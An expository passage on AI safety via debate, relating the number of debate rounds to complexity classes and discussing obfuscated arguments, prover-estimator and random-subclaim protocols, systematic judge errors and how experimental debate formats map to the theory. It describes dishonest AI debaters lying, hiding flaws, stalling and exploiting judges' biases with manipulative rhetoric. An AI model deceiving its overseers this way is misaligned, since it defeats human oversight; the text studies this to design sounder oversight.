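Their results also cover several simultaneous rounds, where the debaters read each round's statements before writing the next and one side has a certain win at every stage. Debates with k such rounds can decide every question in ΣₖP and ΠₖP, but none outside Σ₂ₖP and Π₂ₖP. For ten rounds, which contain 20 statements, the class of questions decided could fall anywhere from level 10 to level 20 of the polynomial hierarchy.

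### Debaters who have to randomise

Irving and colleagues suggest having the debaters make their statements simultaneously if speaking first or second gives an advantage. This makes the game symmetric, but they warn that it may be noisier or harder to learn, because Nash equilibria replace optimal play. In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In the equilibrium of the two-bit game, each player flips a fair coin and wins half the time.

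Simultaneous speeches can put the honest side at a large disadvantage in cross-examination. In the earlier example with three gates, Alice has to falsify at least one output to defend her false claim. If Bob has to point to a gate before seeing her list, she can choose at random which output to falsify, and he catches her only a third of the time. With a million gates, he would catch her once in a million debates on average. Since Alice also always wins when her claim is true, a single win is only weak evidence that it is true.

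Gutoski and Wu (2010), in *Parallel approximation of min-max problems*, discuss games in which both sides may choose their statements at random and the judge may flip coins. The truthful side then needs only a high probability of winning, such as two thirds, against any opposing strategy. They describe the class of questions that one simultaneous round can decide under these rules as essentially a randomised version of S₂P. This class is contained in PSPACE.

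### Coins in a visible debate

If only the judge uses chance, S₂P stays the same. Russell and Sundaram proved this by having the debaters supply strings to replace the coin flips. Suppose the judge flips r coins and has repeated the test often enough to make errors extremely rare. Alice adds r strings of r bits each to her statement, and Bob adds r² such strings to his. A new judge combines each of Bob's strings with each of Alice's by flipping Bob's bits wherever Alice's string has a 1, then runs the old judge with each result in place of the coin flips. Alice wins if every one of Bob's strings gives a verdict for her when combined with at least one of hers.

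If Alice is right, almost every outcome of the coins favours her. When she picks her strings at random, the chance that all r of them fail against any given string of Bob's is at most 2^(−nr). Bob has only 2ʳ strings to choose from, so for n above 1 some choice of her strings works against all of his. If Alice is wrong, a similar count shows that Bob can choose r² strings so that, whatever she writes, at least one of his has no partner among hers. Neither debater needs to see the other's strings. S₂P therefore contains every question that a judge with coins could answer alone with a small chance of error.

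Chance also doesn't raise the level of an alternating debate that the judge only spot-checks. In *Alternation in Interaction* (1995), Kiwi, Lund and colleagues studied a judge who flips O(log n) coins and reads a fixed number of bits from a debate of k messages. When k is odd and Alice writes first, these debates decide exactly ΣₖP, and a corresponding result holds for even k.

A deterministic judge also needs to read only slightly more than a randomised one, if we count the bits read from the question as well as the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that it needs at most about log₂ N + 10 extra bits, where N is the combined length of the question and the transcript in bits. For a combined length of two million bits, that is at most about 31 extra bits.

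### A single prover and a judge with coins

In Babai's *Arthur–Merlin games*, a single prover, Merlin, argues that the answer is yes. Arthur, the judge, sends Merlin only the results of coin flips. When the answer is yes, Merlin must have a strategy that convinces Arthur with probability at least two thirds, and when it is no, no strategy may convince him with probability above one third. The message count includes Arthur's messages as well as Merlin's.

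Babai proved that a game with any fixed number of messages can decide only the questions that a two-message game can, in which Arthur flips coins and Merlin replies. Babai and Moran later showed that even when the number of messages grows with the length of the question, the players can cut it by any constant factor and still decide the same questions.

The proof moves Arthur's coin flips ahead of Merlin's statement. Suppose Merlin writes a statement of 100 bits, Arthur flips coins to test it, and a false statement passes with probability at most one third. Arthur can instead flip the coins for 1,500 tests in advance and ask for one statement that passes most of them. By a standard bound, any particular false statement has less than a 10⁻³⁶ chance of passing most of the tests. There are only about 10³⁰ possible statements, so the chance that any false statement does so is below one in a million.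 Merlin's statement now comes after the coin flips, so it can be combined with his next one. Each reordering makes the messages longer, so the proof works only for a fixed number of messages.

Arthur can prepare his tests before seeing Merlin's statement because most tests would expose a false one. In a debate, Bob has to see Alice's statement before he replies. In the program debate, for example, perhaps only one input in 10³⁰ exposes Alice's program, and Bob has to read the program to find it. Alice can then answer that particular attack in a third message, so extra messages may keep adding power in a debate after they have stopped adding power in exchanges between Arthur and Merlin.

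A judge's coins can replace Bob without changing which questions the game can decide if the number of messages can grow polynomially with the length of the input. Lund and colleagues and Shamir proved that Arthur–Merlin games of this length decide exactly PSPACE, as Feigenbaum (1998) recounts in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*. With any fixed number of messages, Arthur–Merlin games can decide only questions in Π₂P.

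### Two rivals and private questions

Arthur gains little by hiding his coin flips from Merlin. Goldwasser and Sipser showed how to make hidden coin flips public with almost no change in the number of rounds. Hiding information matters much more when the judge questions two rivals.

In Feige and Kilian's game, the judge flips coins in secret and sends Alice and Bob one question each. Each sends back one reply, and the judge rules. Neither debater sees the other's question or reply, and both may randomise. The debater defending the true answer must win with probability at least two thirds. Feige and Kilian proved in 1997 that this game decides exactly PSPACE. An ordinary debate of two messages decides only Σ₂P.

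Each debater makes just one statement in this game, but papers count its length differently. Feige and Kilian count one round, because there is one set of questions and one set of replies. Gutoski and Wu count two turns, because the judge exchanges two messages with each debater. Feige and Kilian's class RG(1) is therefore Gutoski and Wu's RG(2), while Gutoski and Wu use RG(1) for the game without questions.

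Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, show that players in games of this kind can exchange fewer bits if they have more rounds. If a circuit has s gates and its longest path passes through d of them, the players can settle its output in r rounds by exchanging about d^(1/r) bits, multiplied by a fixed power of log s. When d is a million, d^(1/r) is a million for one round, 1,000 for two and 100 for three.

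The formula also helps to explain Feige and Kilian's result. A PSPACE question may need a circuit with exponentially many gates, but polynomial depth is always enough. Both d and log s are then polynomial, so one round of polynomial length is enough. Questions that take exponential time may need circuits of exponential depth, in which case this protocol needs polynomially many rounds to keep the replies short. Feige and Kilian showed that private games with polynomially many rounds decide everything in EXP, the class of questions that an algorithm can answer in exponential time, and earlier work had shown that they decide nothing outside it.

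Gutoski and Wu proved that the class is still PSPACE if the judge finishes questioning Alice before turning to Bob, even with polynomially many messages in each private conversation. Lengths between one round and polynomially many are harder to classify, and *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010) lists every fixed number of turns from three upwards as an open problem.

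### When one debater knows the other's strategy

In the game that Kiwi and colleagues study, Alice fixes her answer to every possible question in advance, and Bob knows all these answers but not which question she will get. They compare Bob to a Republican who has stolen the Democrat's briefing book before the two try to win over a voter.

Suppose two witnesses could prove Alice's claim if the judge questioned them separately. Alice says she knows what both would answer. The judge asks her one witness's question, chosen at random, then gives Bob both questions and asks how Alice would have answered each. If Alice's claim is false, Bob quotes her truthfully and the judge sees that the two answers don't support it. If her claim is true, Bob has to misquote her to dispute it. He doesn't know which question she received, so the judge catches him at least half the time. Further checks reduce the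 chance of error.

This game decides every problem in NEXPTIME, where a yes answer may have an exponentially long proof that takes exponential time to check. This result requires Alice's answers to be fixed. If she may randomise, Bob can know only the probabilities of her answers, and by von Neumann's minimax theorem that knowledge gives him no advantage. The game then becomes Feige and Kilian's, and the class it decides shrinks to PSPACE.

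Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, criticise an earlier protocol because Bob's winning strategy may depend on how Alice cheats. Their own protocol gives each debater an honest strategy that works against every opponent, which they argue makes the training of AI debaters more stable.

All the games in this table have one statement from each debater.

| What the debaters know | Judge | Questions decided |
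|---|---|---|
| Bob reads Alice's statement before replying | No coins | Σ₂P |
| Neither sees the other's statement | No coins | S₂P |
| Each sees only a private question | Secret coins, small error | PSPACE |
| Each sees only a private question, but Bob knows Alice's fixed answers | Secret coins, small error | NEXPTIME |

Counting statements can also overestimate the level. Kiwi and colleagues show that the class for the last game shrinks to NP if the judge may flip only O(log n) coins and each reply has a fixed number of bits. Under the same limits, the class is Σₖ₋₁P for k debaters in alternating teams, each knowing the strategies fixed before their own. Few turns therefore imply a low level only when the debaters alternate, can read the whole debate and face a judge who asks no private questions.

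## What each extra step costs debaters with limited computing power

A debate reaches level k only if the debaters find the winning messages, and the theorems assume they have unlimited time to look. In the debate about shortening a program, Bob has to find an input on which two programs differ. Alice has the harder job of finding a shorter program for which Bob's search must fail. In general, Alice has to answer a question from level k − 1 to check even one candidate for the opening message of a k-message debate.

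Playing a debate optimally is as hard as answering the question. If one program could play both sides optimally, anyone could run it against itself and give the transcript to the judge, whose verdict would be the answer. If the program and the judge both ran in polynomial time, the question would be in P and the debate would be unnecessary.

Lying can take much less computation than arguing honestly. In the halving debate about a simulation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, an honest Alice has to know the state after 2⁹⁹ steps, and Bob has to know it too before he can tell which half is false. A dishonest Alice can write down any state. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* criticises the original theory for assuming that the honest side can simulate exponentially many steps.

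Training might still give Alice a fact she could never have computed from scratch, such as a satisfying assignment for a huge formula. Even then, extra messages would not let the debate decide a larger class of questions. Suppose honest Bob is a polynomial-time program that defeats every false claim. The judge has time to run that program, so Alice can replace the whole debate with a single message containing a program that plays her side, and the judge can play the two programs against each other. Alice has a program that wins exactly when the answer is yes. Barnes and Christiano reach much the same limit in *Debate update* (2020), where they write that if the debaters run in polynomial time, we can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of questions that one message decides when the judge may flip coins.

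Extra rounds can still save a human judge work, because the judge is much slower than the debaters. But this also depends on Bob finding the right place to attack.

### A flaw that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to find. They call this an *obfuscated argument*. It has many parts, at least one of them is wrong, and neither side knows which.

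The standard example concerns prime numbers. By a theorem of Fermat's, if 91 were prime, 2⁹⁰ would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 91. It leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't give a divisor. Suppose Alice says that 91 is prime because it has no divisor from 2 to 5 and none from 6 to 9. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, and because 91 is small, he soon finds the divisor 7.

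Now suppose the number has 2,048 bits and is the product of two random 1,024-bit primes. A similar test quickly shows that it is not prime, but no publicly known method finds its factors in polynomial time on an ordinary computer. Alice again splits the range of possible divisors in half and claims that neither half contains one. Bob is sure that she is wrong, but he can't tell which half contains a divisor. If he guesses, he has an even chance of following the false claim into the next round, where he has to guess again. The smaller prime is below 2¹⁰²⁴, so the debate takes about 1,024 rounds, and his chance of guessing right every time is about 1 in 10³⁰⁸.

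The debate about counting primes took the same form, but there Bob always knew which half was false. When he doesn't know this, each extra round halves his chance of winning.

The judge also can't rule against anyone who relies on a long argument, because honest arguments can be long too. If Alice is right and her case has 1,000 steps, a dishonest Bob can say that one of them must be wrong but that he can't find it. A judge who checks a few steps will find them all correct, but would probably find the same if Alice were lying and only one step were false.

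Barnes and Christiano doubted that the factoring example itself would cause trouble, because the honest side might persuade the judge that factors are hard to find. They worried more about their physics questions, where such arguments seemed possible for every question. Some of the honest arguments had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single claim.

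They conclude that we can trust an argument only if a random search would expose a flaw when there is one. The search would do so if the argument is short enough to search, or if it can be wrong only when many of its parts are wrong.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* uses cross-examination for arguments that are short enough to write out. If Alice's computation takes T steps, the honest side needs roughly T log T steps, even against an opponent with unlimited time. A person has to answer the same number of questions however large T is.

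Alice can't hide a flaw in this format. To argue that the 2,048-bit number is prime by ruling out divisors, she would have to write out about 10³⁰⁸ divisions. If she writes a shorter false proof, Bob can check it line by line.

The drawback is that the debaters can no longer skip most of the argument. In a debate about a large piece of software, for example, Alice has to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. That document may be far longer than the reasoning that produced the software. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts often know an answer through concepts and experience that a layperson lacks. An argument that a layperson could check at every step might then be too long for the expert to write.

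### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the rounds but gives Bob an easier task. Alice splits her claim into a few sub-claims, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a sub-claim whose estimate she thinks is wrong, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and splits that sub-claim the same way. She gains points if she is right about the direction and loses points if she is wrong. In each round before the last, the protocol compares Bob's earlier estimate for a claim with what his new estimates imply about it. In the last round, it compares his estimate with a person's judgement.

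Suppose Alice splits the possible divisors of the 2,048-bit number into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. Bob replies that exactly one of these ten claims is false, with each equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 90% chance of being true. Neither of them knows where the factor is, so the claim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate was off by only ten percentage points. If she splits that range into ten again, his new estimates are off by one point, so she gains very little and Bob never has to find the factor.

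This puts an honest Alice at a disadvantage. Suppose her ten claims are all true and her conclusion needs every one of them. A dishonest Bob can give the same reply, that one of the ten is false and he can't say which. Each of his estimates is only slightly wrong, but together they imply that her conclusion is false. An honest Alice is therefore sure to win only if small errors in the parts of her argument don't change its conclusion. If she has no such argument, the protocol rejects her claim even when both debaters know it is true.

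Bob's task is easier but still takes a lot of computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a bound in which his work grows as 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. This factor is about a billion for 10 sub-claims and 10¹⁸ for 20, so the long lists that saved rounds in the halving debate are impractical here. The proof shows that good estimates exist, but it uses the true answers to construct them, so training would have to find them some other way. The guarantee also holds only on average over the questions. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in its main theorem by changing the definition of a stable argument.

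### Picking a sub-claim at random

Li and colleagues replace Bob's estimates with a random choice. Alice again splits her claim, but now she also says whether each sub-claim is true. A rule that both sides accept determines what her answers imply. Bob may object that the conclusion depends too heavily on a few answers, and Alice loses if he is right. If he doesn't object, he picks one sub-claim at random, and she has to split it.

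Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support a certain statistical assumption, and says that 66 of them do. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, just over one in four, of picking one she is wrong about. If Alice had said that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single error could reverse the majority, and Bob's chance might be as low as one in 50.

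The *sensitivity* of the argument, written ρ, is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. For any rule, ρ is the smallest total weight that can be divided among the sub-claims so that every set of errors large enough to reverse the conclusion weighs at least 1. With 66 supporting papers, a weight of 1/17 on each meets this condition, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. Bob picks each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her errors weigh at least 1 out of a total of ρ, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

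Alice then has to defend a false sub-claim, and the same reasoning applies to the next split. After d splits, the chance that Bob has followed a false claim all the way down is at least

(1/ρ) × (1/ρ) × … × (1/ρ) = ρ⁻ᵈ.

A person judges the claim at the bottom, and if it is false, Alice loses. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, one debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a lie. Running about 3,100 debates raises the chance to 95%, and each debate needs one human judgement. A person who checked everything would have to judge 99⁵ sub-claims, or about 9.5 billion.

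This advantage disappears if the conclusion needs every sub-claim to be true. A single false sub-claim then makes the conclusion fail, so 99 sub-claims give ρ = 99, and Bob does no better than by guessing which one is false. The halving debates are of this kind, with ρ = 2, because Alice's account is right only if both halves are. If Bob guesses in each of 100 rounds, his chance of catching a lie may be as low as 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. Debates with polynomially many rounds have the power of PSPACE when Bob can always find the false half, but if he has to choose at random, each round multiplies the number of debates he needs. Prover-estimator debate has a similar problem, because the difference in reward between an honest and a dishonest Alice shrinks by a factor of ρ with each round.

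Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better under their assumptions. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, being right with 95% probability requires consulting human judgement at least 0.9 × ρᵈ times, or 922 times in the example. This is because a checker who looks at fewer places must neglect some set of sub-claims that would reverse the conclusion if they were wrong, and the errors could be there. The count includes Bob's look-ups as well as the judge's. Writing out the whole argument reduces the judge's share to one, but the debaters then have to work through all 9.5 billion sub-claims.

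The lower bound treats human judgement as a black box that can answer questions but can't be inspected. It also assumes that checking each sub-claim at the bottom requires asking the box a different question. When a computation's code is available, there are better protocols, such as the single-prover games that decide PSPACE. Li and colleagues think it implausible that those methods could work for human judgement, because someone would have to read its "code". They leave open whether relaxing the black-box assumption less drastically would help, or whether Bob could exploit the limits on Alice's computing power.

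### When the judge gets some steps wrong

All three protocols rely on the judge being correct at the end. Suppose a halving debate has ten rounds, so it can end on any of 1,024 steps, and the judge misjudges 1% of steps. If these errors are random, an honest Alice loses only 1 in 100 debates, however many rounds are added, because the judge checks just one step.

If the judge always gets the same steps wrong, Bob can steer the debate to one of them, and Alice loses despite telling the truth throughout. If each step has an independent 1% chance of being one the judge gets wrong, a debate of five rounds, with 32 possible endings, has about a 28% chance of containing such a step. With ten rounds, the chance is over 99.99%.

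Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes building this weakness into the rules. Bob may overwrite the judge's answers to a small fraction of questions, so Alice can win only with an argument that survives that many errors. This result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. It also doesn't specify the set of questions from which the fraction is taken. A judge may be right about 99% of the questions people normally ask, while trained debaters steer towards strange questions, nearly all of which the judge gets wrong. Irving notes that the debaters' behaviour reveals which questions they reach, but the judge's accuracy on those questions is still assumed.

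Arguments with low sensitivity are safer, but the guarantee they give also weakens with depth. If each judgement at the bottom is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion one level up is wrong with probability at most ρε, and the conclusion d levels up with probability at most ρᵈε. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, an error rate of 0.01% at the bottom allows the conclusion to be wrong up to about 10% of the time, and an error rate of 1% gives no guarantee because the limit exceeds 100%.

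That is the worst case, in which errors occur together. If a judge had an independent 1% chance of misreading each of the 66 papers, 17 misreadings would practically never happen, but a shared bias could easily produce them. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) lists biased and context-sensitive judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision. Debaters can exploit such biases. In an experiment reported in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), manipulative rhetoric shifted people's verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it.

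### Debates that end too soon

These demands on debaters are reasons to keep debates short, but a short debate may end before the important facts come out. Kovařík and Carey (2019) study this problem with a simple model in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* The answer to a question depends on certain features of the world. In each round, each debater truthfully reveals one feature, and after N rounds the judge states the probability that the answer is yes. The judge calculates this correctly from the revealed features, but does not account for the debaters having chosen which ones to reveal.

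If the answer depends on at most N features, N rounds are enough, because the honest debater can reveal them all without help. With one more feature, the judge may learn nothing about the answer. Suppose the question is whether ten bits contain an odd number of ones, and each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the honest debater reveals nine bits in nine rounds and the opponent reveals nothing relevant, the judge still thinks that odd and even are equally likely.

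Some questions also favour one side. Suppose the answer is yes only if all ten bits are 1, and all ten are. In five rounds the honest debater can reveal only five of them, so the judge puts the chance of a yes at 1 in 32.

A dishonest debater can also stall. In one of Kovařík and Carey's examples, the opponent reveals an apparent problem that makes the true answer look impossible, and the honest debater must use its next turn to show why the problem doesn't matter. Some problems take several turns to explain away. If four features matter and the opponent has six such problems to raise, each needing three replies, the honest debater may need 22 rounds instead of four.

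The number of rounds also depends on what the debaters are allowed to say. With halving, Alice can make a claim about half of a string at once, but in Kovařík and Carey's model she can only reveal one bit at a time. Kovařík and Carey expect broader claims to make debates faster, though such claims also make obfuscated arguments possible.

Kovařík and Carey suggest testing whether a debate is working by changing who speaks first. If this greatly changes the debaters' rewards, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. For example, suppose the judge expects nearly all of the bits to be 0. Each 1 that a debater reveals then switches the judge from believing that the number of 1s is almost certainly even to believing that it is almost certainly odd, or back again, so whoever speaks last can win.

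## Which level the formats used in experiments correspond to

Most experiments on debate give each side one to three turns. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) had two language models defend opposite answers to a question about a story, over three rounds in which both wrote simultaneously. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used the same format for claims about little-known technologies. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tried single rounds, and rounds in which the second debater reads the first's statement before replying. All three compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. *Debate Training Reduces Reward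 Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, with or without a rebuttal.

The table shows which class each format would decide if the judge were a well-chosen polynomial-time algorithm and the debaters played optimally.

| Format | Messages | Order | Nearest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0 | – | P |
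| Consultancy, or a solution with no critic | 1 | Alice | NP |
| One simultaneous round | 2, written at once | both together | S₂P |
| Solution and critique | 2 | Alice, Bob | Σ₂P |
| Critique of a given answer, then a critique of the critique | 2 | Bob, Alice | Π₂P |
| Solution, critique and rebuttal | 3 | Alice, Bob, Alice | Σ₃P |
| Three simultaneous rounds | 6, written in pairs | both together, three times | between levels 3 and 6 |
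| Three rounds in turn | 6 | Alice and Bob alternately | Σ₆P |

A critique of a critique is the same move as a rebuttal. If Alice chose the answer, the rebuttal is the third message. If the answer came with the question, the debate has only two messages, Bob's critique and then the rebuttal.

The word "round" is ambiguous here too. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, both debaters send a message in every round, and they take turns by alternately sending empty ones. A solution, a critique and a rebuttal therefore take three of its rounds.

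### Answers, judges' questions and hidden texts

When a debater picks an answer from a short list, the choice is a short message and doesn't raise the level. The problems that Kenton and colleagues used in 2026 resemble those of the AIME, an American contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so each answer takes only ten bits. Alice's solution counts as a full message because she writes out her working.

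A computer program is a long answer, and whether it counts depends on the purpose of the debate. In the format of Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model writes a program, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and both then argue in two simultaneous rounds. Suppose we keep only the program and a critique. If we just want to know whether this program is correct, it is part of the question. The critic's counterexample is then the only message, which gives coNP, provided the judge can check it. If we use the verdict to train the model that wrote the program, that model chooses its program in order to win, and the same transcript has two messages. (In the full format, the critic may agree and both debaters can win, so the zero-sum theory doesn't strictly apply.)

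In consultancy, the judge's questions add nothing if the judge is a deterministic algorithm, because the consultant can work out every question in advance and write the whole exchange as a single witness. A judge who asks random questions can learn more. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) places this kind of questioning in PSPACE, like debate, but three rounds of it stay inside Π₂P.

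Experimenters usually make the consultant defend the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. A judge who must never be fooled then needs a checkable proof of whichever answer the consultant defends, yes or no. This restricts consultancy to questions in both NP and coNP.

Khan and colleagues also tested debates in which the judge could comment after each round. A single round can decide any question in PSPACE if the judge questions each debater privately, but that result does not apply here because both debaters saw the comments.

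The classes in the table also assume that the judge can read the whole question. Khan and colleagues hide the story from the judge, so the judge needs the debaters' help even with easy questions about the plot. The closest theoretical model is a string in a black box, where the judge can look up only a few positions. A software tool marks quotations that match the story exactly, and each marked quotation works like a look-up at a position the debater chose. Irving and colleagues note that debate needs evidence like this, which nobody can fake.

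A fixed number of short messages provably can't settle whether a sufficiently long hidden string has an odd number of ones, but that proof doesn't limit debates about a text of this size. The stories have a median length of about 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or perhaps 240,000 bits. For three messages, Håstad's bound is about the cube root of that, roughly 62 bits, up to a constant factor. The transcripts can run to 900 words, or around 40,000 bits.

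The order of turns matters more. Irving and colleagues built a game about a hidden photograph of a cat or a dog, in which each debater may reveal one pixel. Alice can claim that a certain pixel is green without revealing it. If she is lying, Bob can reveal it and win, so if he doesn't, he effectively admits that she is right. Bob can do this only if he has a turn after Alice's claim. In a single simultaneous round, or in the last of three, neither debater can respond to a false claim about the hidden material.

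### Does a short format have a ceiling?

It is tempting to apply the theorem about k messages directly to these experiments:

1. The format has k messages.
2. The judge runs in polynomial time.
3. Both sides play optimally.
4. The questions can grow without limit.

Therefore, the format can't decide any family of questions outside level k. If all the levels differ, a three-message format must fail on some level-four questions. The argument is valid, but no experiment satisfies all its premises.

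Premise 4 fails for every benchmark because a benchmark is a finite list of questions. Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, and Carro and colleagues used 100 pairs of statements. A program could store the answers to any such list, so every one is in P and can be decided without any messages.

A short debate can also settle questions that would normally need a long one, if the questions are small. If Alice and Bob take turns setting the ten variables of a quantified formula, starting with Alice, the debate takes ten messages. But Alice could instead write out her whole strategy in advance, with one value for her first variable, two for her second (one for each choice Bob might make), then four, eight and sixteen. That is 31 bits in one message, and the judge can check it against all 32 sequences of choices by Bob. With 100 variables, her strategy would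 take about 10¹⁵ bits. An experimenter would therefore have to test the same kind of question at increasing sizes to see the limit set by the number of turns.

Premise 1 implicitly assumes that messages can grow with the question, as the theorem allows, but experimenters usually set a word limit. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues limited critiques and rebuttals to between 50 and 150 words and left solutions unlimited. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are about 10⁶⁰⁰ possible critiques of 150 words. No real judge could try them all, but in theory a polynomial-time judge could, because the number doesn't grow with the question and complexity classes ignore constant factors of any size. Taken literally, the theory then limits debates with a solution and a critique to questions in NP, and adding an equally short rebuttal doesn't enlarge the class. Khan and colleagues limited the length of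 every statement, so their debates would decide only questions in P if the judge could read the story.

Premise 2 holds up better, because the argument needs only an upper limit on the judge's power. It still holds if the judge is much weaker than a polynomial-time algorithm. But real judges also have knowledge. A language model has learned facts that might take far too long to compute from scratch. Brown-Cohen et al. and Li et al. instead model human judgement as an oracle, whose answers need not be computable in polynomial time. The ceiling then becomes level k *given access to human judgement*, and nobody knows which questions that includes.

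People also fall short of P in ways the theory ignores. A commenter on Hubinger's post *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) argues that "complexity classes impose scaling limits; humans have resource limits". The commenter says they can solve any satisfiability problem with fewer than ten clauses, although satisfiability is NP-complete, but can't multiply a trillion numbers, although that is in P.

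Premise 3 is the furthest from practice. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues prompted their debaters without training them for the game, and they point out that the theory's guarantees cover only debaters whose training on the judge's verdicts has converged. In 2026, they trained debaters and tested convergence by playing versions saved at slightly different stages of training against each other. Neither role improved consistently after about 40% of the training. This suggests learning had levelled off, but the debaters could still have been missing winning moves.

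When debaters play imperfectly, the judge can even get questions right that are in theory too hard for the format. On such a question, the side with the wrong answer may have a winning strategy, but a debater who doesn't find it may lose. A high score can therefore be the result of weak play by the debater defending the wrong answer.

Hubinger's post states that without optimal play, debate reaches NP, not PSPACE, if we count only answers that a polynomial-time judge can verify. Another commenter concludes more generally that if no physical machine can solve problems outside P, and P is smaller than PSPACE, no trained debater can play every such debate optimally. Safety arguments that assume optimal play would then not cover real systems. The reply was that it is still useful to know what would happen at the optimum, just as a proof that a learning algorithm converges with unlimited data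 gives some reason to trust it. That seems a good reason to prefer one training method over another, but it doesn't tell us what a particular three-turn experiment can achieve.

### Is a critic enough for level two?

Two messages, a solution and a critique, reach level two. They are enough for any task in which one model produces something and another looks for flaws, provided the judge can check the flaw.

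Suppose a model writes a program that should print the length of the shortest round trip through any set of towns. If it prints 120 km for a map where the critic knows a trip of 110 km, the critic can give the map and the trip, and the judge can run the program and add up the distances. If instead the program prints 110 km when the shortest trip is 120 km, the critic can name the map, but no one knows a way to give a short proof, for every map, that a shorter trip doesn't exist. If the debate stops there, the judge has to trust the critic. If the program's author gets another turn, the author has to produce a trip of 110 km and can't. The task therefore needs a third message, a critique of the critique, although "write a program, then find its bug" describes only two.

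Some tasks have no clear level. In ARC-AGI-2, the source of the logic puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that connects them and applies it to a new grid. An answer is correct only if it matches a hidden grid. A critic can show that a proposed rule fails on one of the examples. But two rules may fit every example and still give different answers, and the judge can't tell which one the designers intended.

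The rules for winning can also weaken the critic. In cross-examination, Alice loses if Bob finds one error. But in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the judge decides whether Alice's final number is right, regardless of her reasoning, so Bob may find a real mistake in a solution whose answer is still correct. The judge then has to work out the answer independently. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this removes some of the theoretical advantage.

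Elasky and colleagues conclude from their experiments that a critic helps only if it recognises wrong answers better than the judge does alone, and if the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them. The theory assumes both conditions, since Bob always finds the flaw and H always carries out the check.

### Two ways to read a null result

Extra turns may fail to help the judge because the debate is still too short. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8 on page 1,729. Bob replies that the lemma follows trivially from Theorem 14.2 by Definition 17.6. A judge who had to rule at this point would have learned almost nothing. The debaters need to continue until they disagree about a single inference that the judge can check without knowing the terms. Three turns may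 not be enough to get there, and the PSPACE result applies only to debates in which the number of turns can grow with the size of the problem.

The other explanation is that the task never needed more turns. Finding a formal proof of a given length is already in NP, as is finding the factors of a 2,048-bit number. Contest problems are far easier than the worst cases in NP, and many have solutions of a page or two that a competent reader can check. For such problems, one message is enough in theory. If a third message doesn't help, there must be another reason. The judge may not need help, since the one Kenton and colleagues used in 2026 could solve about two thirds of the problems alone. The judge may also ignore the critic, or the experiment may have too few questions to detect a small effect. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues suggested that training might teach debaters to use later rounds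 to rebut their opponent's earlier claims.

For mathematics and programming contests, the second explanation is more convincing because the solutions are short. The first may still be right about long proofs and large pieces of software, because more rounds can reduce the amount a slow judge has to read even when a question is in NP. An experiment whose solutions fit on one page can't test this.

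### When the limit is too short

Any fixed limit will leave some questions unsettled, but a judge who must choose between two answers will still pick one. Irving and colleagues therefore proposed letting a debater argue that the question can't be settled within the limit. The judge should reward this claim only if the debater can defend it, since otherwise a debater could win every debate by saying that nobody can know. In the holiday debate, Alice might say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. To defeat her, Bob has to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska cancels out or makes hard to compare.

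In the 100-move debate about a game, Alice has to hold out past the last move. Whether Bob can force a win before then is itself a question about a 100-move game. The format can therefore decide whether 100 moves are enough for Bob to win, even if the whole game would take far longer.

Alice has to show that the long lines of play matter when both sides play well, not just that long games are possible. Professional games of Go rarely last more than 400 moves, but Irving and colleagues cite artificial games of over 10⁴⁷ moves.

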